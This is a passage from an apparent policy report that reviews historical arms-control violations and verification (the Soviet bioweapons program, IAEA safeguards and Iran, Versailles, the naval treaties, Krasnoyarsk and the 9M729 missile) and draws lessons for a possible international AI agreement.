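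*Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director for science, estimated the program's workforce at about 70,000 people. Some 40,000 worked for Biopreparat, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers, and roughly 15,000 worked at five defense ministry institutes. Few of these people knew what the whole program was for. Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions on the weapons.

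Zilinskas credits two men with persuading the leadership. Yefim Smirnov was the general who ran the military side for many years. Yuri Ovchinnikov was a biochemist and adviser to the Politburo who feared that Soviet biology was falling hopelessly behind the West. Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics for a generation, and Ovchinnikov probably saw military funding as the fastest way to rebuild it. Former colleagues attribute to him the remark that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though the quotation may be apocryphal. Several of these colleagues thought he cared little about weapons and wanted influence and research money.

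To win that support, Ovchinnikov could argue that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering for weapons. The General Staff, which had the final say, was receptive. It believed that the military balance heavily favored the United States, and Soviet troops had fought Chinese forces along the border in 1969. These motives would have existed without the Convention. The program's advocates wanted to catch up in the science and feared what a rival might do with it, and neither motive depended on American restraint.

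### How the program came to light

The first public sign of the program was an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* recounts that the United States concluded the outbreak had started at a Soviet biological weapons facility. Washington first formally addressed Soviet violations of the Convention in a report to Congress in January 1984. The compliant states therefore had good reason for suspicion within about four years of the Convention's entry into force, though they did not know how large the program was. The R Street Institute goes too far when it writes that they never saw the program coming.

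American intelligence on the program was poor throughout. The standard history is a 900-page book that Leitenberg and Zilinskas published in 2012. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the book by the Federation of American Scientists, quotes their judgment that intelligence reporting in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value" and only a little better in the 1980s. The two historians learned far more from interviews with former Soviet scientists and others than from declassified official records.

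The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main research institutes, who defected to Britain in late October 1989. The American and British governments asked Moscow in March 1990 to end the program. Their leaders and diplomats raised it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. Politburo documents prove that Mikhail Gorbachev knew of the program while denying to President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher that it existed. Soviet officers were also lying to him and the Politburo, according to Leitenberg, so even Gorbachev may not have known all the facts.

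Alibek defected in 1992. That April, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program and ordered an end to it.

More than fourteen years passed between the Convention's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection. In Gan's example, a cheating follower needs only twelve months to catch up, so detection at the Soviet pace would come too late. Tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet program for all that time before a senior insider defected, which is evidence against expecting a large secret project to leak quickly. There were no inspections, and the program's buildings looked like ordinary medical laboratories, so detection depended on foreign intelligence and luck. The delay therefore does not show how well inspections would have worked.

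### Why the later inspections failed

Yeltsin promised to dismiss the officials who had run the program, but they kept their posts. After more defections, the United States and Britain declared in September 1992 that the work was still going on. They pressed Russia into signing a Trilateral Statement that committed it to open the defense ministry's biological facilities. Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks on how to arrange the visits from 1993 until the parties gave up in 1996. Leitenberg blames the failure on the officials who stayed on and on Yeltsin, who had lost interest despite repeated appeals from President Clinton.

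The civilian facilities opened up because their budgets had collapsed, thousands of their scientists were going unpaid, and the United States and the European Union were offering money for peaceful research. Foreigners who came with that money could see that the former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites were doing legitimate work. The army had no similar need for foreign money. In December 1998, Russian and American officers agreed in principle to exchange visits to military biodefense laboratories, but Leitenberg reported in 2014 that the three most important Russian ones were still closed.

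The American assessment of Russia has hardened since then. In 2012, the State Department still called it "unclear" whether Russia had met its obligations, which Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report* criticized. The State Department (2025) assesses that Russia has an offensive program and "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. The public evidence consists mainly of renovations at a former Soviet weapons institute, incomplete declarations, and a law that makes it a crime to disclose information about the old program. This evidence justifies suspicion, but it would also fit a secretive defensive program. If the department has stronger evidence, it is classified. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in 2012 that Russia might be keeping parts of an offensive program, or that matters might be "better than might be feared". They could not tell which because no outsider had seen inside the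 military sites.

The Convention had 186 members at the end of 2024. The department accuses two of them, Russia and North Korea, of running offensive programs today, and raises concerns about China and Iran. All four are autocracies, which supports the critics, but most other autocracies are also members and the department does not name them.

Governments outside Russia still have to ask Moscow for information and may not get an answer. *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (Knox, 2026) reports that the State Department formally asked Moscow for details about a plague scare in October 2026. A worker from a plague research center in Siberia had died, and Russia had told the United States little about it. Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026) reports that Washington accused Moscow of neglecting its international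 health obligations, an accusation about disease reporting, not weapons work.

### Whether Moscow thought America was cheating

American officials had given the Soviet Union a reason to doubt Nixon's word. From 1965, the FBI and the Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American research on chemical and biological weapons. After November 1969, a double agent also told Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological program. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages had stopped by the middle of that year.

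The false messages arrived in time to influence the Soviet decision. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake" in their book. They thought it might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the United States had never ended its program, and so helped motivate the Soviet expansion.

Two years later, in testimony to Congress, Leitenberg took the opposite view with more certainty, concluding that the operation had not affected the decision to violate the Convention. He based this conclusion on interviews with former Politburo staff, foreign ministry officials and senior scientists in the program. The American messages do not appear in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992. Soviet intelligence also never identified a possible site for the supposed American program.

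This evidence is suggestive but leaves the main question open. The papers begin some fifteen years after the decision, and those from around 1971 remain closed. Moscow had been falsely accusing the United States of using germ weapons since 1949, so its public accusations reveal little about what its leaders believed. Ovchinnikov's argument about the Pentagon required only the expectation that there would be a secret American program, not proof of one.

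If the messages did matter, Soviet leaders were acting on the same fear that critics of an AI agreement express today. In Gan's model, that fear is enough to start a race. Nixon's renunciation was genuine, but Moscow had no inspectors who could confirm it. His directive also allowed research on offensive uses where defenders needed it, and a foreign observer would have struggled to tell such research from a weapons program.

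### The CIA's forbidden stock

The CIA violated Nixon's ban by keeping a small stock of biological agents and toxins, which a Senate investigation known as the Church Committee revealed in 1975. The agency had worked with the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick from 1952 to 1970, partly to prepare to assassinate foreign leaders such as Fidel Castro. Wampler writes that the stock included 100 grams of anthrax, enough to sicken or kill millions of people.

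The CIA's stock was tiny beside the Soviet program, and it existed against the president's orders, whereas the Soviet leadership had approved its program. For most of those years the CIA was defying only a directive, since the Convention did not enter into force until March 1975. Even so, the episode weakens the premise that the rule of law makes democracies comply, because American law and presidential authority failed to prevent the violation for about five years. A congressional committee then exposed it publicly, which had no counterpart in the Soviet Union at the time.

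Wampler suggests that such revelations were probably an important motive for the Soviet program. They cannot explain the original decision, which came about four years earlier, but they may have helped the program's defenders in Moscow later.

### What the cheating gained

The Soviet Union gained little clear military advantage from this effort. By 1990, it had tested 13 agents along with the means to deliver them, but Leitenberg concludes that its aircraft could not have carried them to any part of the United States except Alaska. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that Soviet engineers never completed or tested a system for delivering germ warheads by intercontinental missile, despite stories that one existed. The likely targets were China and NATO forces in Europe. After a decade of research, the two historians still could not establish what the weapons were for.

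Secrecy limited the value of the Soviet biological weapons. A government that denies having a weapon can't use it to deter or intimidate anyone, so the program could have been useful only in a major war. In such a war, the United States and its allies could have answered a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet strategist whom Zilinskas quotes, regarded chemical weapons as secondary once nuclear weapons existed. His remark did not cover biological weapons, but using them carried the same risk of nuclear retaliation.

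The United States gave up weapons that its advisers considered of limited use, and it kept its nuclear forces. It did not rebuild an offensive program after it accused Moscow of violations in 1984. This suggests the government did not see the gap as a serious military danger, though law and public opinion would also have made rebuilding difficult.

The more serious loss was in knowledge, as Dodge and Hochberg argue is true of arms treaties in general. For nearly two decades, Soviet scientists worked on germs that would defeat Western medicines. Americans could study defenses, but their intelligence was so poor that they did not know what to defend against. The Pentagon had also carelessly published technical details of its old weapons, which Soviet designers apparently copied. Leitenberg finds that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 was recognizable in the American program before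 1969.

Unlike the follower in Gan's model, the Soviet Union also went beyond what the United States had done before it halted, into genetic engineering. Yet the stocks it held in 1990 still consisted of ordinary strains, despite almost twenty years of secret research on better ones.

The United States could be wrong about Soviet compliance without endangering its security, because that security did not depend on germ weapons. Nuclear arsenals would still exist under an AI agreement, so a secret lead in AI would be militarily decisive only if it could overcome them.

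## Secret nuclear programs inside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 provides for inspections, so its record better shows how much a government can hide from inspectors. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then changed its methods. Iran has been a test case for the newer methods for more than twenty years.

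### What the treaty allows and forbids

The treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. In return, they promise to work toward disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire such weapons, and the treaty protects their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts only ten states that have not committed to doing without nuclear weapons: the five above and five that belong to no nonproliferation treaty.

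This bargain makes inspection difficult, because the same equipment can produce uranium for power reactors or for weapons. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to a few percent for most power reactors and to about 90 percent for weapons. A member may legally build an enrichment plant, so inspectors have to establish what the member does with the enriched uranium.

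### Checking what a state declares

Under safeguards, each state without nuclear weapons declares how much nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors check the declaration by measuring material on site, comparing buildings with the designs the state submitted, and using seals and cameras to monitor material between visits. If the measurements don't match the declaration, the state may have diverted some of the material.

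The IAEA concentrates on detecting diversions of at least a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material a state would need for one bomb. It inspects material that a state could quickly turn into a weapon, such as highly enriched uranium, more often than material that would need years of further processing.

The agency has also changed its rules to get earlier warning of new plants. States once could wait until about 180 days before nuclear material arrived to submit a plant's design. The revised rule, modified Code 3.1, requires them to submit it as soon as they decide to build.

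States accept this partly because the IAEA keeps their information confidential. Its rules, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), forbid the agency to publish information it obtains through safeguards or share it with other states, with narrow exceptions. Even the agency's governing board may receive only the details it needs.

At the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The standard agreement for treaty members without nuclear weapons covers all their nuclear material. But early safeguards concentrated on declared sites, so a government could cheat by building a separate, undeclared plant. Baker finds that inspectors repeatedly missed such plants. Iraq was the most alarming case, because its secret program nearly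 succeeded while inspectors were regularly visiting the country.

In every case Baker reviews of a secret nuclear program inside the treaty, the state abandoned the program or outsiders discovered it before it had produced a weapon. This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of inspections, but discovery doesn't always stop a program. North Korea continued after others found out, and it is now nuclear-armed.

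### Looking for what a state leaves out

The failure in Iraq led governments to give inspectors more power, mainly through the Additional Protocol of 1997, which each state signs with the IAEA in addition to its safeguards agreement. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) explains that the protocol gives inspectors wider access to information and places, so they can look for undeclared activity as well as check declared material. The IAEA could sometimes investigate suspect sites before, but the protocol makes this much less politically difficult.

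A search for a secret nuclear plant usually begins with a clue found outside the plant. National intelligence agencies can choose to share tips with the IAEA, which compares them with its own information. The IAEA also buys commercial satellite images. Work with uranium leaves tiny particles that are hard to remove completely, so inspectors take environmental samples too. They found such particles at several undeclared sites in Iran, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

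None of these methods lets the agency search a whole country. It needs a reason to suspect a particular place and then permission to go there. So the compliant states' own intelligence still matters even with international inspectors, as it did for Soviet germ weapons. But here inspectors can follow up a tip by visiting the site, and a refusal to let them in is also informative.

IAEA analysts also list the routes each state might take to get a bomb, including theft from a declared stock, misuse of a declared plant and construction of a secret one. They estimate whether each route would take up to two years, two to five years, or five years or more. Shorter routes get more inspections. By mid-2025, the agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states.

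This resembles the rule in Gan's model that a shorter response window requires more monitoring. The IAEA also has a standard estimate of how fast a cheater could move, which the designers of an AI agreement don't yet have. Experts from thirteen countries and the European Commission helped define a model secret plant, with standard times for processing a significant quantity of material. The United States and Russia both took part, so rivals can cooperate on technical verification work even when their relations are bad.

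Under the new method, the expected number of yearly visits and other field checks stayed the same or fell for almost all the states concerned, while the agency directed its effort to the more dangerous routes. This does not prove that the effort is sufficient, because the agency had to find a method that fit its existing budget.

### Who has accepted the stronger checks

At the end of June 2025, the Additional Protocol was in force in 144 states, and another 47 had safeguards agreements but no protocol in force. Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). That would bring the total to 146 if nothing else has changed. Some states have been slow to finish the process. Algeria, for example, signed its protocol in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion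 of Additional Protocols* (2024).

The IAEA's strongest judgment about a country is the "broader conclusion", which covers possible secret activity as well as declared material. The European Union notes that the agency has reached it for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others that have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol. A state can lack the broader conclusion without having done anything wrong. Ukraine lost it because conditions outside the country's control keep inspectors from some of its material, though the agency found no sign of a weapons effort there.

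Baker finds no known major failure in states that have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. This is encouraging but not proof that the system works, because few states are known to have attempted a serious violation under these rules, and a secret plant that nobody has found would not appear in the record. The protocol is also voluntary, and a state planning a secret plant has a reason to refuse it.

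### Iran's undeclared work

Iran's early nuclear work fits the pattern of covert violation. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) examines three undeclared locations, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency assesses that they were part of an organized nuclear program that Iran ran in secret until the early 2000s. Iran has not given technically credible explanations for the nuclear material and activities there. Inspectors were still trying to establish the facts some twenty years after the program ended, far too late to stop the violation, although their investigation has kept Iran under suspicion.

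Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily until February 2006, but never ratified it. The UN Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear program between 2006 and 2010. Under a 2015 deal with the United States and other powers, Iran took steps to limit its nuclear work in exchange for the lifting of sanctions. The IAEA confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had taken those steps, according to a timeline by the television station KVIA. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran announced a partial withdrawal a year later. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

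Iran's later progress toward a weapon was mostly visible. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on June 13, 2025, Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 percent. Inspectors had directly verified all but 8 kg of the 60 percent material. No other treaty member without nuclear weapons has produced uranium enriched to that level.

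Monitoring had already weakened in other ways. Since February 2021, inspectors had been unable to visit the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. They could count uranium at known plants but could not tell whether Iran was setting aside machines for an unknown one. Iran also stopped following modified Code 3.1 in February 2021, although the IAEA insists that the rule still binds Iran.

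On June 12, 2025, Iran told the agency of a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The rule that Iran had abandoned would have required it to report the plant when it decided to build it. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning and the visit never took place. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

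### How governments answered

The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on June 12, the day before the bombing started. Alvira (2026) notes in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that this was the first such finding against Iran in nearly two decades. The United States joined the attacks on June 22. Together the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

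They also ended most of the monitoring. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void on November 20, the day the agency's board passed another resolution on Iran's program. In February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium. The agency asked to visit, and Iran refused. The United States and Israel attacked again at the end of that month.

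Diplomacy has not restored access either. In June 2026, American officials read reporters a draft memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, as AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported. Inspectors visited the undamaged Bushehr power plant that month but still have not seen the bombed sites. Iran's security chief has ruled out sending the uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

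On September 9, 2026, the board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, nearly fifteen months after the finding of non-compliance. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reported a vote of 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (Farrey, 2026), a statement for four Western governments, explained that the board had waited to give Iran time to cooperate. The delay may have been sensible diplomacy, but in Gan's example a cheating follower would have overtaken the leader in less time.

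Iran blames the attacks for its refusal to admit inspectors. The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, and they explain some of what happened after June 13, but not the undeclared sites or the finding that came before the bombing. The four Western governments say no technical or safety reason now prevents inspections.

In November 2026, the same governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026). The highly enriched uranium remains unaccounted for. Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave the treaty (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

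Iran remains in the treaty and says it has done nothing wrong, but it openly keeps inspectors out. This is neither secret cheating nor withdrawal. Other governments know something is wrong but cannot tell how serious it is. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if a country stopped admitting inspectors to its data centers during a crisis. The parties would therefore need to agree in advance how long to tolerate a refusal before resuming their own work.

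### How long a breakout would take

In nuclear policy, breakout time usually means how long a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to build it. It does not include the time needed to make the uranium into a weapon and fit the weapon to a missile or aircraft. The estimate depends on how much uranium the state has, how enriched that uranium is, and how many working centrifuges the state can use.

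A state with a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent has already done nearly all the work of enriching it to 90 percent. About 140 kg of natural uranium contains 1 kg of uranium-235. If an enrichment plant could keep all of that kilogram, it would have to remove about 139 kg of other uranium to reach 60 percent, and only about half a kilogram more to reach 90 percent. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, but that doesn't change the conclusion.

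A state can therefore shorten its breakout time for years without diverting anything, as Iran did in plants that inspectors were visiting. The inspectors could report the growing stock of enriched uranium but had no power to stop it. In Gan's model, growing stocks of chips shorten the response window in a similar way.

Inspections no longer allow a reliable estimate of Iran's breakout time. The IAEA says it cannot provide the current size, composition or location of Iran's uranium stock, or the number of its centrifuges. The bombing destroyed much of Iran's known capacity to enrich, which should have lengthened its breakout time, but it also made the remaining danger harder to measure. If Iran kept the uranium and has enough centrifuges at a hidden site, its breakout time could still be short.

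### Why the number of known cheats is a poor guide

Known secret weapons programs are few compared with the 191 states that have safeguards agreements. But many of those states have had little opportunity to cheat, so the low count is weak evidence that governments rarely do. In mid-2025, 99 of them had a simplified arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material. Excluding them leaves 92 states, some of which are nuclear powers that the treaty allows to have weapons.

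The known cases also include only programs that someone found or a government admitted. Suppose outsiders know of four secret programs. If they detect 80 percent of all programs, the true total is about five, but if they detect 40 percent, it is about ten. Nobody knows the detection rate, because calculating it would require knowing how many programs stayed hidden.

The record of secret nuclear programs is likely to be more complete for those that nearly succeeded than for those that stopped early. A state that builds a bomb will probably test or announce it eventually, because a weapon can't deter anyone who doesn't know it exists, while a few years of abandoned research may leave little trace. The record also depends on how cheating is defined, since a late report and a hidden enrichment plant can both break a safeguards agreement.

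Any such count would be limited evidence about an AI agreement, because China and the United States are among the five recognized nuclear powers and are allowed to have the weapons that inspectors look for elsewhere. The NPT record mostly concerns weaker states under pressure from stronger ones. An AI agreement would require two great powers to inspect each other, and the closest precedents are the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow.

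## Arms limits evaded or abandoned, from Versailles to the INF Treaty

Three arms limits between Washington and Moscow broke down. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests in 1961 and later built an illegal radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, and Russia deployed a banned missile, the 9M729. Critics of an AI agreement also cite two older cases, German rearmament after the First World War and Japan's departure from the naval treaties.

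### German rearmament under Versailles

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 volunteers and banned conscription, tanks, submarines, an air force and the General Staff. The victors wrote these terms without Germany and sent about 400 officers, who could inspect any place at any time. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992) counts 33,381 inspections by early 1927. By the spring of 1922, Germany had destroyed about 5.9 million rifles, 104,000 machine guns and 13,000 aircraft.

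The inspectors also found cheating. In the mid-1920s they carried out a five-month general inspection and concluded that Germany had complied in 95 percent of cases. The failures included a surviving General Staff and military training for irregular forces. The Allies responded by keeping their troops in the Rhineland past the agreed date, but they stopped pressing the matter after the Locarno Pact of December 1925 improved relations.

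In late 1926, German Social Democrats told the Manchester Guardian that the German army had produced warplanes, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union. Days later the Allies agreed to withdraw the inspectors anyway. Marshal Foch, the French commander who oversaw the inspections, announced that Germany had fully complied. Time's *Momentous Transition* reported that Foch knew this was untrue, but thought Germany had disarmed enough to make France safe. *Germany's Obligations*, a newspaper item from November 1933, reported that vital parts of the inspectors' report had remained secret until that year.

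Germany gained little military strength from its cheating in the 1920s. Tanner calculates that even if Germany had called up every illegally trained soldier, its forces would have been smaller than France's active forces alone, and they would have had no heavy weapons. The secret research and testing mattered more, because they kept German designers from falling behind. The great military expansion came later and in the open. Hitler restored conscription in March 1935 and sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and the other powers did not stop him.

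Dodge and Hochberg expect China to treat an AI agreement as Germany treated the Treaty of Versailles. But Germany was a democracy when its secret rearmament began, so the case counts against their claim that democracies comply. The German army did hide the extent of its projects in the Soviet Union from its own government. Germans also resented terms they had not negotiated, a grievance countries would not have about an AI agreement they had helped to write.

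### Japan and the naval limits

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain about 500,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan about 300,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. The United States agreed to forgo 771,000 tons of capital ships, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012), a specialist blog. The United States had initially proposed that Japan give up 449,000 tons.

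Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty. Under its terms, notice from one party ended the limits for everyone two years later, so they lapsed at the end of 1936. The R Street Institute argues that the treaty had by then reorganized naval competition in a way that "favored the party willing to defect".

Japan's leaders saw an advantage in the 1922 naval treaty. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) quotes Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō admitting that Japan had no chance of building the fleet it had planned. Senior officers in Tokyo agreed that Japan could not outbuild the United States, and Katō told colleagues that keeping the richer powers tied to a fixed ratio would help Japan. The treaty favored Japan while Japan complied, but by leaving, Japan freed a rival with far greater industrial capacity.

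The United States and Britain were slow to use that capacity. Costlow notes that American shipbuilding did not keep pace with Japan's between 1921 and 1938, and that at times both democracies built less than the treaty allowed. They could have built up to the limits without violating the treaty, so tight budgets explain much of the shortfall. Costlow, who works at the same institute as Dodge, still partly blames the treaty, because Congress hesitated to pay for ships that the next agreement might scrap. An AI agreement could have a similar effect if legislators expected it to last and cut the funding for restarting.

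Japan's lead was real but temporary. In September 1941, a Japanese government document predicted that the American navy would surpass Japan's after the autumn of 1942. Japan attacked that December, partly because it expected to be weaker if it waited. Like the cheating follower in Gan's model, Japan had to use its lead before the other side recovered, but it lost the war when it tried.

Japan would probably not have done better in an unrestricted race. The United States had 15 capital ships under construction in 1921, and completing them would have left Japan further behind. Congress wanted to cut spending and might have refused to fund them, but in that case the United States gave up little by signing the treaty. The R Street Institute is right that Japan had an advantage in 1941, but Japan's industry could not sustain it. The advantage came mainly from slow American and British rearmament,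 to which the treaty may have contributed.

The treaty also shifted competition to cruisers, since countries could build any number of up to 10,000 tons each. Japan took the lead in designing heavy ones. This was legal, so better inspections would not have prevented it. A cap on AI training could similarly push developers toward methods it does not cover.

### The Soviet tests of 1961

In 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union voluntarily stopped nuclear tests, without inspections, while they negotiated a ban. On September 1, 1961, the Soviet Union began a series of more than 40 tests in two months, the largest of 58 megatons. Because tests in the atmosphere are easy to detect, the Soviet Union was abandoning the moratorium openly, but it had spent many months preparing for the tests in secret.

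*Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), the text of an address by President Kennedy, describes the American response. Kennedy authorized underground tests four days after the Soviet series began, and in November 1961 he ordered preparations for tests in the atmosphere. The atmospheric tests were due to start in late April 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet explosion.

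The Soviet Union gained most in large weapons. Fourteen of its tests that autumn had yields of roughly one megaton or more, which raised its total in that range from 16 to 30. The United States had conducted 20, so in two months the Soviet Union had gone from four tests behind to ten ahead. Kennedy said that the series had not given Moscow nuclear superiority, but that another one might if the West stood still. He was asking the public to accept new American tests, which gave him no reason to understate the Soviet gains, but he also had reason to reassure people.

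Kennedy promised never again to offer a moratorium without inspections. He also rejected continuing one while keeping American laboratories ready to test, because he thought top scientists would not keep working on an experiment that might never take place. The government had found the idea "impossible of execution". But less than a year later, in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, Kennedy (1963) said that the United States could resume its program at any time. By then the laboratories had tested recently, whereas in 1961 they had been idle for almost three years. This suggests that readiness is easier to maintain through a short pause than a long one.

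### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defenses against long-range missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edges of each country, facing outward, because a radar in the interior could help guide interceptors. In July 1983, an American satellite detected a huge Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. It was almost 3,000 miles from the northeastern border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Construction had begun several years earlier, but American analysts did not expect the radar to operate until 1987, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported. The United States had missed the start of the violation but detected it about four years before the radar was expected to operate.

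Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space. In an internal note from December 1986, published by George Washington University, a Soviet official acknowledged that the radar broke the treaty. The motive seems to have been cost. *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), by the analyst Michael Krepon, draws on the account of two former Soviet experts, who explained that a permitted site in the far north had brutal weather and no infrastructure. Soviet leaders chose the easier site and prepared a cover story.

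The radar gave Moscow almost no military advantage. The Federation of American Scientists judged in 1984 that all the American accusations of that period, even if true, would amount to "Not much" strategically. A single vulnerable radar could not provide a missile defense, and the Soviets never finished building this one. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* cites a 1989 report that an attacker could overwhelm the 100 Soviet interceptors.

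Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic weapons, and Washington made the radar's removal a condition for it. Moscow first offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for nine or ten more years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. In October 1988, Moscow halted construction and proposed an international space center on the site. A year later, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation. By May 1990, workers had begun taking the radar down, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty throughout the dispute and left in 2002.

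### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed more than 2,600 missiles. Russia probably began secretly developing a replacement by the mid-2000s, according to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a press briefing.

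Russia disguised its tests of the 9M729 missile by exploiting an exception in the INF Treaty, which allowed flights beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia flew the 9M729 well beyond that distance from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one. Each test could look legal on its own, but together they helped Russia develop a banned weapon.

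American officials learned of the tests in 2008, according to Roll Call's *Hill Wants Answers on Russia's Fielding of New Missiles* (2017), but did not publicly accuse Russia until 2014. The disguise may explain part of the delay, since officials could know about the missile without being able to show that it was illegal. Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Says Russia Fired Treaty-Breaking Missile 23 Times* reports that the State Department raised the matter with Russia more than 30 times from 2013. Russia denied any violation and asked how the United States knew. It did not acknowledge that the missile existed until the United States published its name in late 2017.

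Russia had already deployed a first battalion in December 2016, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Russia Reportedly Deploys New Cruise Missile*. By 2019, when the United States withdrew, Russia had four battalions, and Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, cites evidence of a possible fifth since then. Russia thus had an illegal missile in the field for more than two years while the United States complied with the treaty. Coats believed Russia wanted to hold the United States back while quietly building a force that threatened Europe. Of the five cases, this is the closest to what critics of an AI agreement fear.

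The 9M729 gave Russia a useful but limited advantage. An American general told Congress that the missile put most American facilities in Europe at risk. Coats describes it as cheap and hard to destroy, and says that it let Russia save its other missiles for other uses. But Russia could already strike many of the same targets with similar missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty had never banned.

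The United States took several years to field a counterpart. In 2024, five years after the withdrawal, the US Army sent its Typhon launcher, which can fire missiles that the treaty had banned, to exercises in the Philippines. The treaty's end also freed Russia to expand its missile arsenal openly. Russia fired the 9M729 at Ukraine at least 23 times between August and October 2025, according to United24 Media's *Russia Uses 9M729 Missile That Triggered US INF Treaty Exit*. In September 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia planned to test a ballistic missile with a range of 800 kilometers, as Heins (2026) reported in *Russia plans to test new ballistic missile with 800-kilometer range*.

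### Failure to detect and failure to respond

The table compares when other governments learned of each breach or exit with how long they took to answer it.

| Case | When others knew | Main response or remedy | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament | Violations from the early 1920s | None that stopped open rearmament | No effective response |
| Japan's naval exit | Notice in 1934 | American navy due to overtake Japan's after autumn 1942 | About 8 years |
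| Soviet nuclear tests | September 1961 | Atmospheric tests due in late April 1962 | Almost 8 months |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | July 1983 | Soviet admission in October 1989 | 6 years and 3 months |
| 9M729 missile | Tests known in 2008 | American withdrawal in 2019 | About 11 years |

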